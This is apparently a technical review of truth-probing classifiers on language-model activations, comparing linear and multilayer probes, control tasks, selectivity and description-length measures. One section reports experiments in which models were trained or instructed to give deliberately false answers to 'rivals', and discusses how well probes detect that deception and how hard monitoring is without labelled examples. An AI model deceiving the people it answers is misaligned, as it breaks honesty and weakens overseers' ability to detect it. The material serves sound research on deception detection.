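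Adding negated statements to the training data makes the task easier. After training on both affirmative and negated statements, all four probes scored above 0.5 on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B. They did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for animal classes, element symbols and Spanish translations. The training data again covered the facts in the test statements, but not in these combinations.

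### From statements to questions and answers

A detector will often have to judge answers to questions, which look quite different from "The salmon is a fish". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* therefore also applies the probes trained on simple statements to two question sets, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The first is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The test uses 50 questions per subject, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer, for a total of 5,700 question-answer pairs. The second is TriviaQA, where the probes judge 20 answers per trivia question that the model generated.

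The probes transferred to both sets and generally ranked answers better when the prompt began with a few solved examples. On MMLU, they performed almost the same whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. The probes apparently respond to the last answer in the prompt and not to the truth of everything before it.

Probes trained on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC on held-out MMLU questions than probes trained on simple statements. This may be because the MMLU labels come from the answer key, whether or not the language model has learned the answer. When it hasn't, its activations contain little information about the label, so the probe is in effect training on noise. Llama-3.1-8B has probably learned more of the simple facts, so its activations contain more information about their labels.

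The SVM had the best AUROC and calibration on both question sets. The results appear as bar charts without printed values, so the size of its lead is unclear. Its better calibration may be due to Platt scaling, which was applied only to the SVM's scores, using five-fold cross-validation. Logistic regression's probabilities came straight from training, where it can separate the classes almost perfectly and become overconfident. A fair comparison of calibration would apply Platt scaling to every probe. Platt scaling is less likely to explain the SVM's lead in AUROC, because it normally leaves AUROC unchanged.

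#### Was the SVM linear?

The main text calls the SVM linear, but the appendix names NuSVC, a classifier from the Python library scikit-learn that uses an RBF kernel by default. The appendix doesn't mention a kernel. If the experiments used the default, the best probe in this comparison had a curved boundary, and the paper's conclusion that simple linear probes are sufficient has less support. Either kernel fits the published description, so the SVM's lead isn't evidence for a flat or a curved boundary.

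The one setting that the appendix does give, $\nu = 0.5$, may matter more than the kernel. NuSVC uses $\nu$ instead of the penalty $C$. With $n$ training statements, the weights $\alpha_i$ in the SVM's score have to satisfy

$$0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i = \nu, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i t_i = 0$$

Since no weight can exceed $1/n$ and the weights have to add up to 0.5, at least half of the training statements must be support vectors. No statement can have more than twice the average weight. At $\nu = 1$ on a balanced set, every weight would equal $1/n$, and a linear SVM's direction would be

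$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i x_i = \frac{1}{2}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

which is the mean-difference direction. With $\nu = 0.5$, a linear SVM is thus a compromise between the widest margin and the mean difference. This could make it less sensitive to a few unusual training statements than a weakly penalised logistic regression. An RBF version would have the same limits on its weights. If it also kept scikit-learn's default $\gamma$, which is small for activations with thousands of coordinates, its boundary might be almost flat anyway. Running NuSVC with both kernels on the same activations would show whether the difference matters.

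#### How useful was the best probe?

Although the SVM leads, it isn't a strong detector. In a further test on TriviaQA, 55.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were correct. At a threshold of 0.5, the SVM accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures mean that it kept 93% of the correct answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. A higher threshold would reject more wrong answers, but also more correct ones.

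The same probes were also tested on answers based on a passage in the prompt, using two sets of reading questions (SciQ and BoolQ) and one set of news summaries (XSum). The SVM again had the best Brier score. Logistic regression and the multilayer probe varied more from run to run than the SVM and the mean-difference probe.

### Typos, translations and word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how well probes work when statements are reworded. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed their labels. The tests covered four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements, and ten language models from four families.

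To put these changes on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $u_i$ given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, high perplexity was associated with word sequences that are rare in those data.

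Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. On the True-False statements and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for a multilayer probe modelled on SAPLMA. Asking the language model directly whether each statement was true gave a steeper slope of −0.64.

The difference between the two probes is too small to be meaningful. The paper even gives two slopes, −0.46 and −0.43, for the multilayer probe on the same model and dataset. The units are also unclear. The paper describes the slopes as standardised, but the one for MMLU is −1.76, and a regression with one predictor can't have a slope below −1 if both variables are standardised. The slopes are therefore more useful for comparing probes than for predicting how much AUROC a detector would lose.

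Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the altered text before testing them on more text of the same kind, so a falling AUROC means that the probes could extract less information about truth from the new activations. If the language model had kept this information in a form that only a curved boundary could use, the multilayer probe's AUROC should have fallen more slowly than the linear probe's, but it fell at least as fast. There are two possible explanations, and hidden layers wouldn't help with either: heavy typos may stop the language model from recognising the city or animal in question, and machine translation may change the meaning of some statements and make their labels wrong.

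### A fixed probe on four styles of medical text

A detector in use can't be retrained for every new style of writing, so Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on one style and tested them on others. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and colloquial internet English. The researchers trained the probes on 400 of the questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

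The table gives the average AUROC over four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The multilayer probe has one hidden layer of 128 units. The probe's gains for each style come from an earlier version of the test, which included the training questions in the three unfamiliar styles.

| Style | Logistic regression, held-out questions | Multilayer probe's gain, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
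| Textbook | 0.775 | +0.027 |
| Patient | 0.728 | +0.011 |
| Clinical notes | 0.631 | +0.039 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | +0.015 |

On held-out questions only, the multilayer probe gained 0.037 on average. Its confidence interval overlapped logistic regression's in 15 of the 16 combinations of language model and style. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the multilayer probe extracts no meaningful additional signal, but overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two probes are equal when both score the same statements. The average gain was positive in all four styles, so the multilayer probe may have a small advantage here.

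A small advantage wouldn't show that the boundary needs to be curved. The multilayer probe stopped training when its score on validation data stopped improving, which limits overfitting, but logistic regression used the default penalty of $C = 1$ without tuning. Given how much tuning this penalty helped Rathmayr and colleagues, a tuned logistic regression might well close a gap of 0.037.

The mean-difference probe was slightly worse than logistic regression on textbook prose, with an average AUROC of 0.754 against 0.776 at the same layers. On clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data, the mean-difference probe was better for all four language models, by 0.070 on average. Mishra and colleagues suggest that logistic regression's L2 penalty makes it too specific to textbook prose.

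The formula for logistic regression's weights points the other way. As the penalty $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink and every predicted probability $p_i$ approaches 0.5. On a balanced training set, this gives

$$w \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \frac{1}{2}\right)x_i = \frac{n}{4\lambda}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

A very strong penalty therefore turns logistic regression into the mean-difference probe. If the mean-difference probe transfers better, the penalty was probably too weak. One could check this by increasing $\lambda$ in steps and measuring the AUROC on clinical notes each time.

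Other choices in the same study mattered at least as much as the classifier. When Mishra and colleagues chose the layer using only textbook prose, the average AUROC on the other three styles was 0.160 lower than on textbook prose. Choosing one layer using all four styles halved the gap to 0.080. Training on a mixture of the four styles, with the same number of questions, raised the AUROC on the other three styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.033.

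Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. For logistic regression on Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial text. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy on clinical notes was 54% to 60% across the four language models. Platt scaling fitted on textbook examples reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.34 to 0.14, but 15 of the 16 combinations remained above 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration.

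Negation caused errors here as well. One correct answer stated that the drug bromocriptine was not likely to be the cause of a patient's symptoms, and the logistic regression gave it a probability of 0.000. Mishra and colleagues sorted 32 of the most confident errors by hand and found that 7 were correct negated statements that the probe had rejected.

### New subjects, datasets and tasks

When Mishra and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on seven medical specialties and tested it on eight others, AUROC fell by only 0.031. Changing the dataset had a much larger effect. For the probe trained on MedQA, AUROC fell by 0.12 on the medical questions in MMLU. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, it fell by 0.21 to 0.56, barely above chance.

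Mishra and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA. AUROC stayed at 0.56 with the original answers but rose to 0.73 when Claude rewrote the answers too. They suspect that the wrong answers in MedMCQA are harder to tell from the right ones, but the rewriting itself may explain the rise. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten MedQA text. On the original MedMCQA answers, the same method scored 0.52, which is close to chance.

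A probe trained and tested on the original MedQA answers, where length barely predicts correctness, still had an average AUROC of 0.65, so length can't explain the whole result. But the main probe scored about the same on the medical questions in MMLU, so some of the apparent loss between datasets may come from moving from Claude's answers to the original ones. Some of the apparent robustness to style may also come from a length cue that all four styles share. This problem affects every classifier, since linear and multilayer probes can both use length if the activations represent it.

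#### A multilayer probe that transfers worse

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, compared a linear and a multilayer probe on a different judgement, whether a source's evidence is sound. The language models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as a company's customer retention. One source describes its statistical method, which can be suitable for the task or mere jargon. Some versions also include impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval based on 2,400 customers that is 0.06 percentage points wide when it should be about 3.5.

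Pradhan and Goley trained probes on two distinctions: sound method versus jargon, and possible versus impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one of three subjects (venture capital, marketing or public health) and tested it on another. The linear probe used the difference in means, and the multilayer probe had one hidden layer of 256 units. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairs of training and test subjects.

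| Language model | Distinction | Mean difference | Multilayer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Method | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Method | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 32B | Statistics | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Statistics | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The multilayer probe did worse than the mean-difference probe where the mean-difference probe transferred, by 0.16 in Qwen and 0.08 in OLMo. It did no better where the mean-difference probe was near chance. However, a probe for impossible statistics reached an AUROC of 0.995 within the venture-capital chats in OLMo, so the activations did contain a signal there, but it didn't transfer to the other subjects.

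The comparison may have favoured the linear probe. Pradhan and Goley used layer 8, where the mean-difference probe transferred best, and the multilayer probe might have done better at another layer. They also describe only one configuration of the multilayer probe. Each subject uses a small set of message templates, so a flexible probe can fit the templates' wording instead of a distinction that applies to all three subjects. This is a plausible reason for poor transfer, and more varied training data might improve it.

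#### Harder tasks need another direction

Poulis and colleagues found that some tasks required a different direction even when the subject stayed the same. They tested linear probes on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists had only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Their activations therefore contained linear information about truth, but the probe trained on two-city lists didn't learn the right direction.

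The wording around a statement also changes the direction a probe learns. For simple city statements, the direction learned from the bare statement was almost at right angles to the one learned when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Adding such a question also improved some transfers considerably. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to city statements without the question, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Poulis and colleagues show that changing the layer, task or prompt can drastically change the results of the same classifier. They trained only linear probes, so their results don't show whether a multilayer probe would transfer better from short lists to long ones.

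### When the training labels fit two rules

Sometimes the training examples don't determine what a classifier should learn, whichever type is used. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built such a case as a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The language model should give the true value if the user is an ally and the opposite value if the user is a rival. It answers with a letter, and the code linking letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

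Suppose a probe trains only on conversations with allies. If the secret value is 1, the truth is 1 and so is the answer that the model should give. The two labels agree in every training example, so a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. In conversations with rivals, the labels are always opposite, which means that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

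The probe may have learned the prescribed answer, so a low AUROC for truth in these conversations is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model then gave a false answer to every rival in the test. At the last layer, a logistic regression trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with rivals. A logistic regression with the same penalty, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

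The second probe had roughly 700 training examples instead of 350, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including rivals. But more conversations with allies could not have separated the two labels. A multilayer probe trained only on allies would have had the same problem, because extra capacity doesn't add information about which rule is intended. Training only on affirmative statements creates a similar ambiguity, because $t_G$ and $t_P$ both separate true from false among them.

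The ambiguity doesn't always produce a reversed ranking. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. In these models, the probes trained on allies had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 for truth. Researchers therefore can't predict from a probe's good accuracy on allies how it will behave with rivals.

In a second experiment, the performance of newly trained probes depended heavily on the exact wording of the training prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals, and for each of 14 wordings compared a newly trained logistic regression with one fitted to a reference wording and left unchanged. On rivals, AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the retrained probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the unchanged probe. With the most extreme wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same conversations with rivals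 the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986.

An unchanged probe is not always the better choice. In another version of the game, the model has to work out the secret value by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on stated values, with both allies and rivals, had an AUROC as low as 0.282 on this version in the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes retrained on the new version reached 1.000 by layer 24. The original probes may have been relying on a copy of the value stated in the prompt, which is not available when the model has to infer the value.

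Training on both kinds of conversation also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have when monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone.

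## Does a strong probe read the model's representation or learn the task itself?

A truth probe can label new statements correctly because the language model already represents which ones are true, or because the probe itself computes part of the answer. The difference matters mainly for interpretation, since researchers may otherwise conclude that the language model represents a truth label that exists only in the probe's output.

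Most methods for checking whether a probe reads the model's representation or learns the task itself come from research on grammar. Barez and colleagues date the height of that work to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued which properties, such as syntactic categories, a classifier could extract from activations. A classifier can learn from examples alone that "city" is a noun, but it can't learn that Krasnodar is in Russia from statements about other cities. If a truth probe is right about cities that were absent from its training data, and nothing else gives the answer away, the facts must have come from the language model. A truth probe is therefore less likely than a grammar probe to have learned the task itself, but there are still three ways it can score well without the model representing truth.

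It can memorise facts that the training and test data share.

It can use something that merely accompanies truth, such as text probability in the city statements or length in the rewritten medical answers.

Finally, the probe can compare two facts that the language model represents separately. In that case, the probe rather than the model computes whether the statement is true.

### A comparison that only the probe makes

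Suppose a dataset has cities in only two countries, Russia and Peru. While processing a statement, the language model recalls which country the city is in, perhaps because this helps it predict the word after "is in". It also represents the country the statement names. Let $u$ be +1 if the recalled country is Russia and −1 if it is Peru, and let $v$ be defined the same way for the stated country.

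| Statement | $u$ (recalled) | $v$ (stated) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnodar is in Russia | 1 | 1 | true |
| Krasnodar is in Peru | 1 | −1 | false |
| Lima is in Peru | −1 | −1 | true |
| Lima is in Russia | −1 | 1 | false |

These are again the four points that no line separates. If the activation holds only $u$ and $v$, the language model has represented both values needed to judge the statement but hasn't combined them. A linear probe fails, while a network with two hidden units labels all four statements correctly and would do the same for new cities in the two countries. That held-out accuracy would look like strong evidence that the model represents truth, even though the probe combined $u$ and $v$ itself.

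With more countries, the comparison is still easy for a multilayer probe. Let $r_k$ be 1 if the recalled country is country $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_k$ be the same for the stated country. One hidden unit per country is enough:

$$h_k = \max(0,\; r_k + c_k - 1), \qquad s = \sum_k h_k - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A unit outputs 1 only if the model recalls that unit's country and the statement names it, so the score is 0.5 for a true statement and −0.5 for a false one. SAPLMA's first hidden layer has 256 units, which is more than the number of countries.

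A probe of this kind depends on the countries in its training data. It probably wouldn't work for a country missing from that data, and would be even less likely to work for chemical elements. Holding out whole countries or topics is therefore a stricter test than holding out cities. If a probe succeeds on a new topic, it is less likely to have learned to compare recalled and stated facts, but it could still have done so if the model represents them in a similar format across topics.

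### Why linear probes are not exempt

A linear probe can't multiply $u$ by $v$, which is the main argument for using one in interpretation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues that if a weak classifier can separate true from false statements, the language model must already have transformed them into a separable form. But linear probes have more capacity than their simple formula suggests.

To fit a set of labels $t_i$ exactly, a linear probe has to satisfy one equation per statement:

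$$w\cdot x_i + b = t_i$$

With 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,097 unknowns, the weights and the bias. If 4,097 activations are in general position (no single hyperplane contains them all), the equations have exactly one solution for any choice of labels. This is where the earlier figure of 4,097 comes from.

With more statements, some labellings become impossible. Cover's function-counting theorem gives the share of all labellings of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that a flat boundary can fit, again barring unusual alignments:

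$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ fair coin flips. For $d = 4{,}096$, it is almost exactly 1 for the 6,084 True-False statements, one half for 8,194 statements, and below 0.001 for 8,500. Perfect training accuracy on any of the datasets in the first section is therefore no evidence of a truth direction, even for the simplest probe. A strong penalty on the weights makes a perfect fit harder to reach but doesn't change the count.

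A linear probe can also benefit from non-linear steps inside the language model. Each feed-forward network computes thousands of non-linear functions of its input. If one of them is $\max(0, u+v)$ and another is $\max(0, -u-v)$, a linear probe can add the two and label all four statements correctly, even if no later part of the model combines these functions. The probe then contributes only a sum, which is much less than a multilayer probe can contribute, but it is still the first to compute the label.

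### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained each probe twice on the same activations, once on a real task and once on a control task whose labels are arbitrary. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

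One of their real tasks was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adverb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred, so "cat" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The probe can identify the word from the activations, but it has to memorise the word's random tag, because that pairing exists only in the training labels.

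The test sentences repeat most of the training words, so memorising those words raises test accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

The second real task was to identify the word that each word depends on in the sentence's dependency tree. The control version randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word.

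Hewitt and Liang used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and trained their probes on about 40,000 sentences. For the dependency task, the simplest probe is bilinear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of products between the coordinates of two words' vectors. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
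| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The multilayer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on tagging, but far better at memorising random tags. Its small advantage may therefore come from its greater capacity. The linear probe also memorised the random tags of most words.

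On dependencies, the multilayer probe led by 3.3 points. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear probe, and that a multilayer probe may be worth using there despite its lower selectivity. They also found that small hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a penalty on the weights each made multilayer probes more selective in some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common remedy at the time, did not help consistently.

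Selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, so a low value isn't evidence that the probe memorised anything on the real task. Hewitt and Liang therefore also compared the errors of ten linear and ten multilayer probes. The multilayer probes often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them into a label that the language model doesn't represent. This resembles the comparison between a recalled and a stated country, except that here the combination led to a wrong answer.

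### A control task for truth

A control task has to repeat something between training and test. If each statement's label is decided by a coin flip and no statement or fact occurs twice, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, and every probe gets 50% on average, however large it is. Selectivity would then be the accuracy on the real task minus 50 percentage points, and would rank the probes in the same order as accuracy.

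Accuracy on the training statements would still be some evidence of a probe's capacity. Azaria and Mitchell measured this accuracy for SAPLMA when they permuted its labels. Hewitt and Liang distinguish such tests from their control tasks because fitting pure noise shows how expressive a network is in general, whereas a control task shows what a probe can do with the structure of a particular task.

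For city statements, one could flip a coin for each country instead. If the coin lands heads for Peru, every statement that places a city in Peru gets the label 1, whether it is true or false. All statements about a given city go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe is tested on new cities, mostly in countries it saw in training. If 95% of the test statements name a country that also occurs in training, the highest achievable accuracy is 97.5%, since guessing gets half of the rest right.

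A linear probe may well nearly match a multilayer one on this task, because there are only about 200 countries. If each has its own direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a weighted sum of the activations can give each country any label. The task would then show that both probes can memorise countries. Memorising them doesn't help on the real task if half of the statements naming each country are true, but it could help if the split is uneven.

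Testing whether a probe can compare facts itself requires a different control. One could assign each country a random partner, for example Peru for Russia and Japan for Peru, and label a statement 1 if it places a city in the partner of its real country. "Krasnodar is in Peru" would be labeled 1 and "Krasnodar is in Chile" 0. The set should contain only false statements, so that a truth direction cannot help the probe. Nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent these arbitrary pairs, so a probe that succeeds on new cities must be combining the recalled country with the stated one itself. A multilayer probe that passes this test could have done the same on the real task. A probe that fails it but labels real statements correctly is more likely to be using a truth signal already present in the activations.

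### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple or selective. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$, which is the amount by which observing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

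The entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty without the representation, which is one bit for a balanced set of true and false statements. Nobody can calculate $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average log loss on new data, $H_q(T\mid R)$, can never be lower in expectation. This gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

Suppose a linear truth probe has a log loss of 0.30 per statement and a multilayer probe has 0.20. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts these to 0.43 and 0.29 bits. If half the statements are true, the labels have 1 bit of entropy, so the linear probe gives a lower bound of $1 - 0.43 = 0.57$ bits on the information the activations contain about truth. The multilayer probe raises this bound to 0.71 bits. The bound is exact when the probe's probabilities match the true ones, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. In this framework, the distinction between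 extracting a property and learning the task is a false dichotomy.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best possible model for the tagging control is a lookup table that returns a word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also interpret the errors on names ending in "s" differently: the multilayer probe was more accurate overall, so in their view the linear probe gives a misleading picture more often.

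This reply answers a different question from Hewitt and Liang's. A lower overall error rate makes the multilayer probe the better estimator of information, but it doesn't show whether the language model had combined the two features.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that a model's activations can't contain more information about a property than the input sentence does, because the model computes them from that sentence. Under the mild assumption that different sentences always give different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing specific to the model, which limits the usefulness of their measure.

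The text of a statement about a city's location determines whether the statement is true. In a balanced set of true and false statements, the activations therefore contain the full bit of information about truth, whatever the language model has learned and even if its weights are random. A perfect probe could in principle identify the statement from its activation and look up the answer in an atlas. No probe trained on a few thousand statements can do this for unseen cities, so the results of real probes are still informative. They measure how easily the information can be extracted, since its amount is the same in every case.

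Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend that future research define ease of extraction more rigorously. They accept that simple probes may reveal how a model structures its information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) studies whether a few coordinates or many encode a property. It ranks probes by how much information they recover, but likewise concedes that this ranking doesn't match its question about structure.

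One part of the framework helps rule out correlates. Pimentel and colleagues estimate how much information a representation adds to a simpler quantity by training one probe on each and subtracting their log losses. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. On tagging, BERT added information in only five of eleven languages. For truth, one could train a small classifier on text probability and answer length, then measure how much adding the activations lowers the log loss.

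Such estimates can be wrong when training data are limited. In Turkish, BERT's vectors appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information than fastText's, which is impossible in theory because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The probes had failed to extract all the information the vectors contained.

### Measuring the effort with description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring ease of extraction by description length. Suppose two people have the activations for a set of statements, but only one has the true/false labels and wants to send them to the other. Without a probe, each label takes one bit. A good probe makes the labels predictable, so they take fewer bits, but the sender must also communicate the probe. The description length is the total number of bits sent. A probe that needs a complicated rule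 to predict the labels accurately takes more bits to communicate, which increases the description length.

Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights explicitly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and the length is

$$L = \underbrace{\text{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi)}_{\text{bits for the probe}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i}\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_i\mid x_i)}\Bigr]}_{\text{bits for the labels}}$$

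Here $\pi$ is a distribution over weights that both people agree on in advance, and $\rho$ is the one that training produces. The first term measures how far training moved the weights from $\pi$ and how precisely it set them. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe.

The online code never sends the weights. Both people start with the same untrained probe, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next one. For two classes, with blocks ending at statements $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the length is

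$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr)$$

A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early. In the following made-up example with 1,600 statements, both probes are equally good in the end:

| Statements sent | Probe's training set | Probe A, bits per label | Probe B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
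| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total length | | 370 bits | 630 bits |

The online code thus summarises a learning curve in one number, and researchers can calculate it with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Layer 0 of ELMo represents each word without its context. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second.

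| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 test with ten sizes of multilayer probe. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The variational method also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it cut the probe's second and third layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

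Description length would be useful in comparisons of truth probes because it makes the choice of probe size less important. But we can't tell from it alone whether a probe extracts a verdict or computes one. The network that compares $u$ and $v$ has only two hidden units, so its rule is short. If the activations represent both countries clearly, a probe might learn the comparison from few examples and also get a short code. We would have to compare its code length with that of a linear probe on the same activations, or with the code length for the randomly paired countries.

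### Control accuracy also depends on the activations

Control tasks are based on the assumption that a probe's accuracy on arbitrary labels depends only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*. They ran the tagging task and a control version of it on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If the assumption were correct, control accuracy should have been the same for both models.

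They also tested a method without a separate classifier. It places up to 200 learned vectors before the text, and the language model predicts the label as its next token. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random weights: real | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
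| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods when the weights were random. A probe has to identify a word before it can learn the word's random tag, and identifying words was apparently easier with trained activations. The two kinds of control gave opposite rankings. The learned prompt had the lowest selectivity, but it learned the least from a random model, where it barely did better than always choosing the most common tag.

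In a related result, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggested that word identities are harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe on that layer relies on them less.

Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. Comparing a linear and a multilayer truth probe on the same layer is still reasonable, because both have the same input. A difference in selectivity between two layers or two language models is harder to interpret, since it may only reflect how easily a probe can identify the countries. The GPT-2 comparison is imperfect for this reason, because logistic regression used only the last layer while the multilayer probe used a learned mixture of all twelve.

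### Random weights and shuffled labels for truth probes

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* applied the random-weight control to truthfulness probes. It replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, trained four probes on 70% of the statements about animal classes, and tested them on the other 30%.

| Probe | AUROC, random weights | AUROC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
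| Multilayer probe | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Mean difference | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| SVM | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The topic has only 164 statements, which leaves about 49 for testing. An AUROC near 0.5 on a test set this small has a standard error of about 0.08, so even 0.58 is compatible with chance. The difference from the results with trained weights is far too large to be due to chance.

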